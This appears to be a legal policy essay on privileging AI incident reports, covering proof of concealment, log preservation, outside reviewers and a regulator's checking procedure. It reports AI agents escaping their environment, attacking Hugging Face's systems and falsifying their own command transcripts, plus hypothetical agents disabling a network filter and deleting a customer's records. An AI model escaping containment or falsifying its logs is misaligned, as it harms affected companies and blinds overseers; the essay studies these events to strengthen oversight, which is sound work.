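A statement is "material" if the truth could have changed what the authority did, such as whether it warned other developers or demanded a repair. Misstating the number of escapes would be material, but misstating an engineer's job title rarely would be. The words "did not believe" cover someone who makes up a plausible cause without knowing the real one. They follow the English definition of fraud in *Derry v Peek* (1889), which includes statements made without belief in their truth but excludes honest carelessness.

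The phrase "so that the report was misleading" distinguishes a half-truth from a report that is merely short. "Kept it from the report's author" stops managers from avoiding the exception by assigning the report to someone who doesn't know what they are hiding. "No genuine purpose" is deliberately hard to satisfy. A privilege is meant to appeal to a developer's self-interest, so a developer that wants both to inform the regulator and to keep its analysis from plaintiffs has a genuine purpose and keeps its protection.

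The 14 days in subsection (2) are long enough for engineers to confirm a correction, and close to the 15 days that SB 53 allows for a first report. The period starts when the developer discovers the mistake, so a developer doesn't lose protection because of an error that nobody notices for a year. The phrase "clearly identifies what is missing" lets a developer withhold the details of a security flaw it hasn't fixed, as long as it tells the regulator that it is doing so. The regulator can still demand those details or penalize the developer for refusing to provide them.

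Subsection (3) applies the whole-report rule, and "any personal protection" refers to the separate bar on using an employee's statements against her.

Subsection (4) goes further than *Fincken*, but inconsistency alone does not trigger it. If the report estimated that the filter was off for nine days and better evidence later shows that it was off for two, a witness can truthfully say two without making the report admissible. The developer can also deny liability and make the plaintiff prove its case. But if the developer's witness testifies that the filter was never off, and the developer knows that is false, the judge can let the jury read the sentence about the nine days. The phrase "needed to correct" keeps out the rest of the report, and also that sentence if the logs already prove that the filter was off.

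Subsection (5) lets prosecutors and regulators put an allegedly false report before a court without first proving that it has lost protection. The subsection is limited to public authorities because otherwise any private plaintiff could read the report just by alleging that it was false. As under Moran's bill, a customer could not use a truthful report to show that the developer lied in its advertising, which is a serious loss for the customer. But an exception for claims about misleading public statements would expose truthful reports in many of the cases the privilege was meant to cover, because a plaintiff can easily add such a claim to one about an incident, as California's lawsuit shows.

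## Proving concealment in court without destroying the privilege

An exception for concealment is useful only if someone can prove that it applies. A public authority can put an allegedly false report before a court under subsection (5) of the model clause, but a private plaintiff such as the logistics company must show that the report is a sham before being allowed to read it. If the judge gives the plaintiff the report to settle that question, the protection is lost before the judge has decided whether the exception applies, but the developer can lie with little risk if the judge refuses to look at the report at all.

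The logistics company has never seen the report about its deleted records. Challengers in the leading cases usually knew roughly what the protected material contained, so those cases make this problem look smaller than it is. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Zolin* (1989), tax investigators already had partial transcripts of the tapes they wanted a judge to hear. In *Motorola v Hytera*, Lord Justice Males (2021) considered settlement meetings that one of Motorola's own lawyers had attended. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Williams considered four internal documents that Meta had handed over and then reclaimed as privileged, so the District's lawyers could argue from memory.

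### The claim and the first showing

The developer must first claim the privilege and describe the document. American lawyers list these descriptions in a privilege log, which must let the other side assess each claim without revealing protected content. For an incident report, the log should give the report's date, the authority that received it, the incident it concerns, the number of pages and any attached records. It should also name the people who wrote and approved the report, because the exception depends on what they believed and the plaintiff may want to question them.

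Courts are fairly lenient about poor descriptions. Williams thought Meta's log insufficient but declined to treat the privilege as lost, because she had read the documents herself. In the *Property Alliance* litigation, RBS claimed legal privilege for the papers of a committee that oversaw both investigations and possible lawsuits. According to JHA's *High Court orders RBS LIBOR documents to be inspected and disclosed* (2019), the bank had not explained the basis of its claim, so the judge told it to give the papers to the court for inspection. An AI statute could make court inspection the standard response to a vague log.

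A recent ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI should reassure developers who worry that a fuller description will itself waive the privilege. In 2022, OpenAI deleted two training datasets made from pirated books. Its lawyers later wrote that it deleted them because they were no longer in use, and then claimed that its reasons were privileged. A magistrate judge held that OpenAI had waived its privilege. Judge Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, overturned her decision because the lawyers' statement had not revealed any legal advice. He also held that OpenAI did not put its state of mind in issue merely by denying that it had infringed copyright willfully. By the same reasoning, a developer could describe its report and deny liability without having to disclose the report to plaintiffs.

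The challenger then has to give the judge a reason to read the report. In the United States, communications between lawyers and clients lose their privilege if the client used them to further a crime or fraud, and *Zolin* sets the test for when a judge may examine them in private to decide whether this happened. The Internal Revenue Service wanted two tapes of conversations with lawyers for its investigation of the taxes of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may examine such material in private if the challenger offers facts "adequate to support a good faith belief by a reasonable person" that doing so may reveal evidence of the crime or fraud. The Court set this threshold low because a private reading intrudes much less than disclosure. It still required a threshold to prevent "groundless fishing expeditions" and to spare judges from searching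 large records without help from the parties.

The challenger may use any relevant evidence that it obtained lawfully and that no court has found to be privileged, even if the evidence reflects the contents of the disputed material. Hubbard's side objected that this would encourage litigants to seek out disaffected employees, but the Court did not think that risk justified excluding what those employees reveal. An AI statute needs to preserve this rule expressly. Under Moran's bill, a report may not be "otherwise used" against the developer, and a court could read those words to bar a plaintiff from telling the judge what a former engineer remembers of the report.

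Even when the threshold is met, the judge may decline to read the privileged material. The judge can consider how much of it there is, how important it is to the case and how likely it is to prove the exception, and can wait if unprivileged evidence might first show whether the exception applies. For an AI incident, that would usually mean ordering the developer to produce its logs before the judge reads the report.

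In California state courts, the judge might not be allowed to inspect the report at all. Section 915 of the state's Evidence Code generally prevents a judge from requiring disclosure of information to decide whether it is privileged, with exceptions for a few privileges such as trade secrets. The U.S. Supreme Court noted this rule's effect on the Hubbard tapes. While the federal case was pending, a state judge had refused to consider the taped conversations and found the other evidence of fraud too weak. If California created a reporting privilege without expressly allowing the judge to inspect reports privately, a developer would argue that section 915 prevents the judge from inspecting even a false one.

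### From private inspection to appeal

The judge who inspects the report should not also decide the facts of the case. An American jury will not know what the judge has read, but many claims have no jury. California judges, for example, decide claims for civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, including one of the state's claims against OpenAI. English judges have the same concern about settlement talks. Males quotes an earlier Court of Appeal decision that it would be undesirable for the trial judge to decide whether a defendant had made disputed admissions. A second judge or a magistrate judge can inspect the report instead.

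Judges can still reach opposite conclusions after reading documents privately. Meta's four documents contained messages in which researchers discussed advice from its lawyers about studies of teenagers' mental health. Williams read them and found that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove" and "block" research to limit Meta's liability. In October 2025, she held that the crime-fraud exception applied. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

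Two California courts considered the same documents and refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that the federal court agreed that lawyers' advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged. But Meta still had the versions of its research documents from before and after the advice. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions so the plaintiffs could see every change, and kept the messages about the advice privileged. The plaintiffs could try again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

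The federal court's approach is better suited to incident reports. The court gave the plaintiffs the facts without opening the privileged messages, and it made continued protection depend on the company keeping its word. A judge could likewise order a developer to produce its complete logs while keeping the report sealed for now. The logistics company may no longer need the report if the logs show how the agent deleted the shipping records, but the judge has a much stronger reason to open it if the logs have disappeared.

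After the judge reads the documents, both sides need a chance to argue. *Brief Amici Curiae* (2026), which the business groups U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in support of Meta, complains that Williams refused to consider further evidence once she had read the documents, whereas the federal court in California had sworn statements from the employees involved. The groups have an obvious interest in a strong privilege, but they are right about this, because a sentence that looks false to a judge may rest on a technical definition that an engineer can quickly explain.

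The challenger has to argue about a document it can't see. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal.), the plaintiffs challenged every redaction in one document, and the judge read all of it privately. For an incident report, the judge could release a copy with the disputed passages blacked out, or write a neutral question such as "Does an attempt that the outer firewall blocked count as an escape?" Showing the full text to the challenger's outside lawyers would produce a better argument, but it should be a last resort because they could not forget what they had read when choosing whom to question next.

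The ruling can reveal what the report contains, so the judge may need to write a sealed version as well as a public one. The public version should also state what the judge has not decided. Williams stated that she had found only probable cause for the exception, and that the question of whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or misconduct was not before her. Likewise, a finding that a developer probably lied to a regulator should allow the report to be disclosed without binding the jury.

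If the exception applies, the judge should limit who receives the report and what they may do with it. Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal judges order that disclosing a document in one case does not waive privilege in any other, but it covers only attorney-client privilege and lawyers' work product. A reporting statute would need its own version. Even then, one court's order can weaken another's. The federal court that protected Meta's messages allowed the plaintiffs to return if the documents became public elsewhere.

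The developer will want to appeal before it hands over the report, because a later reversal can't undo what the plaintiff has learned from it. American courts rarely allow such early appeals. The US Supreme Court held in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009) that a party ordinarily can't appeal an order to disclose privileged material until the case is over. The party can ask a higher court for a writ of mandamus, an order correcting the lower court, but the standard is very demanding. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), Meta could have succeeded only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding against it. A reporting statute could instead give the developer one early appeal with a short deadline, and keep the report sealed until the appeals court rules.

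### How the standards of proof differ

*Zolin* covers only when a judge may privately review the document. The Supreme Court left open how much proof a challenger needs to obtain it, and American courts disagree. In New York, Stein applied the Second Circuit's test, which requires probable cause to believe that the communication itself furthered a crime or fraud and was intended to help commit or conceal it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice point out that other courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have required proof that the exception more likely than not applies. English courts use two other tests.

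| Decision | What the court decides | What the challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zolin* (US, 1989) | Whether a judge may read lawyer-client material in private | Facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the reading may reveal evidence of crime or fraud |
| Second Circuit test, as applied by Stein (US, 2026) | Whether the holder must hand over the material | Probable cause that the communication furthered a crime or fraud and was meant to do so |
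| *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (England, 2024) | Whether legal privilege ever existed | That the wrongdoing is more likely than not, on the material available |
| *Motorola v Hytera* (England, 2021) | Whether a court may hear what someone said in settlement talks | Unambiguous impropriety |

*Motorola* arose from a US lawsuit against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, for stealing Motorola's trade secrets. The jury awarded Motorola more than $760 million. At settlement meetings before the verdict, Hytera's finance chief spoke of a "retreat to China". Motorola's lawyer understood this as a threat to move assets beyond the reach of any judgment. Hytera said he had only described what would happen to its business if Motorola seized its assets in the West. An English judge thought Motorola had a "good arguable case", meaning a plausible basis in the evidence, and froze Hytera's English assets.

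The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Males wrote that the test was still unambiguous impropriety and that "[n]othing less will do", even at an early stage of a case. It is far easier to argue that someone made an improper threat than to prove it, so under the lower test people would have to watch every word in settlement talks. He added that a party that can't use a statement from the talks is no worse off than if the talks had never happened, but a party that gets drawn into a lawsuit about what it said would have done better to refuse to negotiate. He accepted that this would leave some abuses hidden.

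Both sides in *Motorola* knew what had happened at the meetings but disagreed about what it meant. Lord Justice Males observed that the exception had almost always succeeded where a recording or a written message put the words beyond dispute. An incident report is written, so nobody will dispute its wording. But a plaintiff still has to prove that the words were false and that someone responsible knew it. An outsider could almost never prove that unambiguously before reading the report.

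The other English case concerned Karam Al Sadeq, a Jordanian lawyer imprisoned in Ras Al Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates. He sued the law firm Dechert and three of its former partners over an investigation they had conducted for the emirate's government (Popplewell, 2024, *Karam Salah Al Din Awni Al Sadeq v Dechert LLP*). He wanted documents that the defendants said were privileged. English law does not extend privilege to documents created to further iniquity, the legal term for fraud, crime and similar wrongdoing.

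Except in unusual circumstances, the court's test requires the decision maker to conclude, from the evidence available at the time, that the iniquity probably took place (Goudie, 2024, *Legal Professional Privilege (LPP)*). Milbank's *New merits threshold for the 'Iniquity Exception'?* reports that the court rejected both a stricter test, a "strong" prima facie case, and a looser one, a "real prospect" of success. The decision maker is often a party rather than a judge, because English parties have to apply the test themselves when they choose what to disclose. Fountain Court Chambers notes that the court ordered the defendants to review their own documents again rather than reading them itself.

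Oddly, English judges describe legal privilege as a fundamental human right but make it easier to defeat than the protection for settlement talks. This is partly because iniquity prevents legal privilege from arising at all, so the court in *Al Sadeq* was deciding an ordinary question of fact, while the court in *Motorola* was deciding whether to override an existing protection. The iniquity rule is also narrower than it sounds. Goudie quotes the court's explanation that a client who gives a solicitor a false story to use in litigation does not lose privilege for that reason alone, because solicitors deal with such clients in the normal course of their work.

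An AI statute should combine the American test for reading a report with the *Al Sadeq* test for releasing it. Probable cause is too low a standard for release, because it can be met even when the developer was probably honest. Unambiguous impropriety is too high, because a manager could usually defeat it by believably explaining what she thought at the time. A statute that requires proof of a "sham" without naming a standard of proof would leave each court to choose its own.

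### Checking the label under European cartel law

The EU's ban on disclosing cartel confessions, which Article 6(6) of Directive 2014/104 calls leniency statements, applies whether or not the confession is honest. Under Article 6(7), a claimant can ask the judge, with reasons, to read a statement, but only to check that it fits the legal definition. The judge may hear from whoever made the statement and may get help only from the competition authority. If the statement fits the definition, the claimant may not see it.

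To qualify, the statement must be a voluntary account of what the company knows about the cartel and its part in it, written specifically to obtain leniency. The definition excludes pre-existing information, so if a company attaches an old email about fixing prices to its confession, claimants can still obtain the email. If only part of a document qualifies, the court can release the rest under its ordinary rules.

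This procedure would work well against a developer that uses its report to hide other records. Suppose the developer has attached the security engineer's pre-incident memo about the filter to a 60-page "supplemental report" that contains only two pages of explanation. The judge can release the memo without deciding whether anyone was dishonest. The procedure takes perhaps an hour, so the plaintiff should need only a plausible reason to request it.

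But the procedure can't detect a lie, because a leniency statement that leaves out half of the cartel's meetings still qualifies as one. Competition law can tolerate this because a company that withholds evidence risks losing its immunity, and because other members of the cartel may confess and contradict it. By contrast, usually only one company knows how often its AI agents have escaped. A reporting statute should therefore use the European check as a first stage and keep a separate procedure for false reports.

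### Three versions of one report

Suppose the developer's agents reached the internet without permission 40 times in one spring, and on the last occasion deleted the logistics company's records. The regulator asks whether this had happened before, and the developer answers in a privileged report. In the later lawsuit, the logistics company obtains the network logs, and its expert counts 40 escapes. The developer's report could take three forms.

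In the complete version, the developer reported all 40 escapes. Besides the logs, the plaintiff has a blog post in which the developer called escapes "rare". The post may mislead the public, but it is not evidence that the developer misled the regulator, and the logs are consistent with an honest report. The judge should refuse to read the report for now and let the plaintiff rely on the logs. If the judge did read the report, it would stay sealed because it gives the correct number of escapes.

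In the corrected version, the developer first reported 28 escapes because its engineers had searched only one of two log archives. They found the other 12 on June 3 and told the regulator on June 12. The privilege log lists reports dated May 10 and June 12, and an engineer testifies that the team was still discovering escapes in June. A reasonable person could suspect that the May report was false, so the judge reads both reports and asks for records showing when the engineers searched the second archive. Because the developer made an honest mistake and corrected it within the 14 days the model clause allows, the judge rules that the exception does not apply, and both reports stay protected.

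In the false version, the developer reported ten escapes. The on-call team had kept a spreadsheet of all 40 for its repair work, and the file's access history shows that the manager who approved the report had opened the spreadsheet two days earlier. The regulator also published a bulletin stating that all developers together reported 14 escapes that quarter, so this developer can't have reported all 40.

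That is easily enough to let the judge read the report. The developer answers that it counted only escapes that affected another company. But the report describes its ten cases as "every occasion on which an agent reached the internet without authorization", and the spreadsheet uses the same definition for all 40. The judge finds it more likely than not that the manager knew the number was false. Under the model clause, the whole report loses its protection. The judge orders the developer to give it to the plaintiff's lawyers and experts after a short delay to allow an appeal, and bars them from passing it to anyone else. Employees who took no part in the deception keep their personal protection.

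| Version | May a judge read it under *Zolin*? | Released on probable cause? | Released if concealment is more likely than not? | Released only for unambiguous impropriety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Mistaken but corrected | Yes | No, once the judge sees the correction | No | No |
| Missing 30 of 40 known escapes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the manager offers a credible innocent explanation |

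The false version is easy to expose only because of the spreadsheet and the bulletin. Without them, the plaintiff would have the same evidence as in the complete version, a set of logs showing 40 escapes, and the judge would have no more reason to read one report than the other. If a plaintiff's expert has counted the escapes from the logs, the statute could let the judge ask the regulator privately whether the developer reported a substantially lower figure. If it did, the judge would be justified in reading the full report. The regulator would answer only one question, and an honest developer would lose no protection.

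### Delay, tactics and technical judgment

Disputes over even a few documents can take a long time. The District of Columbia filed its motion about Meta's four documents on August 18, 2025. Williams ruled in about two months, but Meta asked her to reconsider and then sought an immediate appeal. She refused both requests, and the law firm Beasley Allen reports that she set a deadline of January 12, 2026, for handing over the documents. The appeals court rejected Meta's petition in July 2026, 11 months after the District filed its motion. A small company with a $400,000 loss may not be able to wait that long.

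Plaintiffs can also abuse the procedure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice warn that routine challenges would give plaintiffs a new way to force settlements, because companies already bear most of the cost of discovery. The threshold for private inspection filters out some weak challenges. Courts would deter others by requiring plaintiffs to pay the costs of a challenge if they had no reasonable basis for accusing the developer of lying. The developer should pay if the judge finds that it lied.

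Several plaintiffs may challenge the privilege for the same report in different courts, as happened with Meta's documents. After an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiffs could include the attacked company, its customers and several states. Congress could send every challenge involving a report to a federal regulator to a single court. If that court upheld the privilege, later plaintiffs would need new evidence to reopen the question. This would save time and prevent a developer's protection from depending on which judge ruled first, although it would be inconvenient for plaintiffs in distant states.

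Judges may also struggle to understand what they read. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a grand jury case in which a judge had reservations about an in camera inquiry because the background events were complex. Agent logs are likely to be even harder to follow. To decide whether a report omitted 30 escapes, a judge may have to work out whether 30 log entries represent separate escapes or one agent that kept reconnecting.

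A special master, usually an experienced lawyer whom the court appoints for a particular task, can help if the main problem is the number of documents. In litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, Merck, the manufacturer, claimed privilege for about 30,000 documents. The judge first read them himself. After an appeals court suggested using a sample, he appointed a law professor who specialized in privilege to examine about 2,000. In the OpenAI copyright case, the magistrate judge likewise read only a sample. Sampling suits a large collection of drafts and emails, but it could easily miss the one paragraph in which a developer gave a false count.

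The judge needs a neutral expert for technical questions, and Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows federal courts to appoint one. The expert should first use the unprivileged logs to count the escapes, under a definition that both sides have seen, and only then compare the count with the report. Both sides can challenge the expert's method without the plaintiff seeing anything privileged. The expert could use an AI model to search the logs, provided the developer under investigation did not supply the model and the expert keeps the instructions and results for both sides to check.

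Such an expert may be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developer, compete with it or hope to be hired by it. The regulator's staff will often have the necessary knowledge, which is one advantage of the European rule that lets the judge consult the authority. But if the regulator accepted a false report without checking it, its staff may be reluctant to admit in court that the developer fooled them. They can reliably tell the judge what the developer reported, but someone else should assess whether it was true.

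## Detecting false or partial reports before anyone sues

A plaintiff who asks a judge to read a privileged report already has some reason to suspect it, usually because an incident caused harm and the lawsuit produced logs. Most false reports would never reach a judge. If a developer's agents escape 40 times and only the last escape harms anyone, there is no victim to sue over the other 39. A developer that leaves those 39 out of its reports will probably never have to defend the omission, so the threat of losing the privilege is a weak deterrent. A fine may not deter much either. If regulators catch one false report in fifty, a $1 million fine costs a dishonest developer an average of $20,000 per false report.

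The exception for concealment works only if someone compares reports with evidence that the developer did not select. Much of that evidence is on the developer's machines and may not last long.

### Preserving logs, transcripts and models

Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents to the system (for example, its training data), its context (a malicious instruction hidden in a web page) or its cognition (a misunderstood request). To tell these apart, an investigator needs the logs and tool details that belong in an incident report, plus documentation of the system and access to it. In the case of the disabled network filter, an investigator would use the transcript to see what the agent tried, the filter's settings to see why it succeeded, and the exact model version to test whether the agent would do the same again.

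American companies must preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a developer may not expect one after a near miss. If a company loses data it should have kept, a judge cannot tell the jury to presume the data was unfavorable to the company unless the company meant to deprive its opponent of it, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Aviation has a stricter rule. After an accident, an aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them (49 CFR 830.10). An AI statute could likewise require developers to keep original records until the regulator releases them.

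Repairs can destroy evidence too. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the package server that its agents had taken over, which "had the side effect of clearing the message board", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI adds in its technical report that it preserved the old server's storage. That storage may contain the erased messages, but OpenAI does not specify in either account whether it does. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the rest of that period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

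After the July 19 alert, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected cluster. This was sensible security work, but OpenAI does not mention copying the machines first. A preservation duty should require companies to copy compromised machines before repairing them, unless copying would delay containment.

Storing a model safely can also prevent investigators from examining it. OpenAI encrypted the internal model that drove most of the attack and restricted access to it, so METR could not question it. The statute should require the developer to keep the exact version of the model and run it for investigators in a secure environment.

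Logs also need protection from the agents. METR estimated that agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but a developer should keep at least one copy of its logs on a system that agents can't alter.

### The missing tenth of the agent logs

In September, Kahn (2026) asked in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* why OpenAI had not preserved "about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity". He gave no source for the figure. OpenAI mentions no such loss in its technical report or the accompanying blog post.

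The number probably comes from METR, which estimated that the final set of transcripts it received captured "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the main message board between July 7 and July 13. METR attributed the gap partly to container resets, which returned an agent's workspace to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. It put the loss from resets at 3 to 4%. Other transcripts ended early, but METR did not know how many. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no evidence that it had.

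The record was therefore incomplete, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI threw away a tenth of its logs. A regulator should ask whether the company still has the missing endings elsewhere.

An earlier gap was much larger. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI searched in more detail and found the agent for six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

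OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR learned only at this stage that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. Even if no one had lied, an analysis that accurately described every transcript in the first set could have missed most of the attack.

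METR could measure the gap because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. If a developer hands over only some of its transcripts, sampling them can't reveal what was left out. The regulator needs a second record to sample from, such as network traffic or the bills for computing time.

### What outside reviewers can see

METR's investigation shows what outsiders can find and how much they depend on the company. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

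OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the general terms of their work. They published a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. These terms were better than those of a June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. For METR's earlier study of several developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies likewise approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

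In the fall, two developers let outside reviewers stay longer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

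| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Six days on site, with datasets on request | Findings on seven agreed questions, and the general terms | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI with four assessors, November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays | Confidential information |

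NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable.

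For incident reports, the scope of each agreement matters more than its length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither describes checking what OpenAI tells regulators, though Apollo's team might come across an unreported escape while studying internal deployment.

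Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests having reviewers verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, which would suit the task better. A reporting statute could have a reviewer test a claim such as "Our agents reached the internet ten times this spring" against the logs and send the result straight to the regulator, without the developer's redactions and regardless of any confidentiality agreement.

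Reviewers who need a company's goodwill also have reason to soften their criticism. METR acknowledged that it considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting in outside reviewers after future incidents when it made drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator can reduce that pressure by choosing the reviewer and guaranteeing access.

### Powers to inspect, signatures and corrections

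Kahn argues that the limits on METR's investigation show the need for a regulator that can compel developers to hand over evidence. Such a regulator would not need to prove that a report was false before demanding the developer's logs. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate a company because it suspects a violation, or "just because it wants assurance" that there isn't one. Entering the developer's offices would be harder, because *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) generally requires inspectors to have consent or a warrant. A judge can, however, grant a warrant under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of a specific violation.

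Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts, and obtain access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

A demand for documents lets the company choose how to search for them, and California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material. An inspector who watches an engineer search the network logs can see which archives the search covers. But the inspector has to know what to ask for, and few regulators employ people who understand a frontier developer's systems.

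A signed certificate would let the regulator see the search behind a report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their financial reports. Willfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. A rule from New York's financial regulator is closer to this problem. Each year, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign either a certificate that the firm complied with the cybersecurity rules or an acknowledgment that it did not.

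SB 53 does not require an officer to sign an incident report. A certificate for AI incident reports should list the archives that staff searched, the ones they did not, how they defined an escape, and any records already lost. In the earlier example, the developer first reported 28 escapes after its engineers overlooked one of two log archives. A certificate listing the archives would have let the regulator ask about the other one immediately. The model clause depends on who approved the report and what that person knew, and a certificate would help establish both.

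An officer whose staff have kept her ignorant may certify a false report without knowing it is false, and the threat of prison could lead officers to write vague reports. The officer should therefore certify that she made a reasonable inquiry and believes the report, but she should not have to guarantee that every number is right.

The model clause's duty to correct gives a developer 14 days after it discovers a mistake, so a company that stops investigating may never have anything to correct. The statute could require a second signed statement 60 days after the first report, either amending it or confirming that the developer has completed its search and found no errors. Failing to file that statement would be a violation, which the regulator could detect from its own records.

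### Victims, other companies and employees

Victims hold records that the developer can't edit. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials in its agents' files, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. If OpenAI had kept quiet, those records could have led a regulator to it.

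Hugging Face published its own account on July 29. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that account includes code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's report has no code and omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. A regulator that received both reports could look for events that appear in only one.

Victims can't see what happens inside the developer, though. Between July 13 and July 19, the agents turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's scope didn't include that period, so the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of it.

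Cloud providers and software suppliers can provide some of the missing information. A supplier that learns of a new flaw from one developer can tell the regulator which other developers run the same software. Competitors may also report suspicious activity, but they benefit from making a rival look careless, so a regulator should treat their reports as leads to check.

Employees are the best source on incidents that stayed inside the company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates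 to the person who reported through it.

These protections leave out some likely witnesses. They don't cover contractors, who are not employees, and they cover the engineer who switched off the network filter only if she is responsible for safety risks. The engineer could still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees generally when they report suspected violations of law, but a contractor could not. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers reports of AI Act violations, also protects contractors and former staff.

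A reporting privilege could make whistleblowing harder if the company's lawyers restrict the report to a few readers. An engineer may know that there were 40 escapes but not that the report mentions only ten. The statute should give everyone who investigated the incident a copy of the final report and a way to send a written disagreement to the regulator. It should also state that showing a privileged report to the regulator or to one's own lawyer does not breach any duty of confidentiality. A financial reward might bring more people forward. The SEC, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

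### A checking sequence for the regulator

Suppose a developer files a protected report of 10 escapes in one spring, but its logs contain 40. The regulator has received no complaint, but it could still check the report in five steps.

1. **Freeze the records.** On the day the report arrives, the regulator orders the developer to preserve its network logs, transcripts, alerts, staff messages and model versions, including anything due for automatic deletion. It also asks for a cryptographic hash of each archive, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, so the developer can supply it immediately.

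2. **Match the report against independent data.** Before reading the report's explanation, an official collects what others know, including victims' reports, the cloud provider's traffic records and notices from software suppliers. The traffic records show unusual connections from the test environment on 23 days, while the report lists escapes on eight. Some of the connections may be legitimate downloads, so this is a reason to look further.

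3. **Sample the raw logs.** If the 30 omitted escapes are scattered among 10,000 agent runs, a random sample of 100 runs has only a 26% chance of including one. A sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance. But if all 30 fall among the 600 runs that made outside connections on the 23 days, a sample of 100 of those is almost certain to find at least one. The regulator should also sample some of the other runs, in case the traffic records missed something.

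4. **Question the gaps.** The regulator asks the developer to list every occasion on which an agent reached the internet and to state the definition it used. It holds back the escapes it has already found, so that it can check whether the answer includes them. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a firewall that blocked the other 30 attempts.

5. **Record the findings separately.** The regulator keeps one file on whether the report was accurate and another on the incident itself. The first may quote the report, as the model clause allows. The second contains only evidence from other sources, with a note of when and how the regulator obtained each item.

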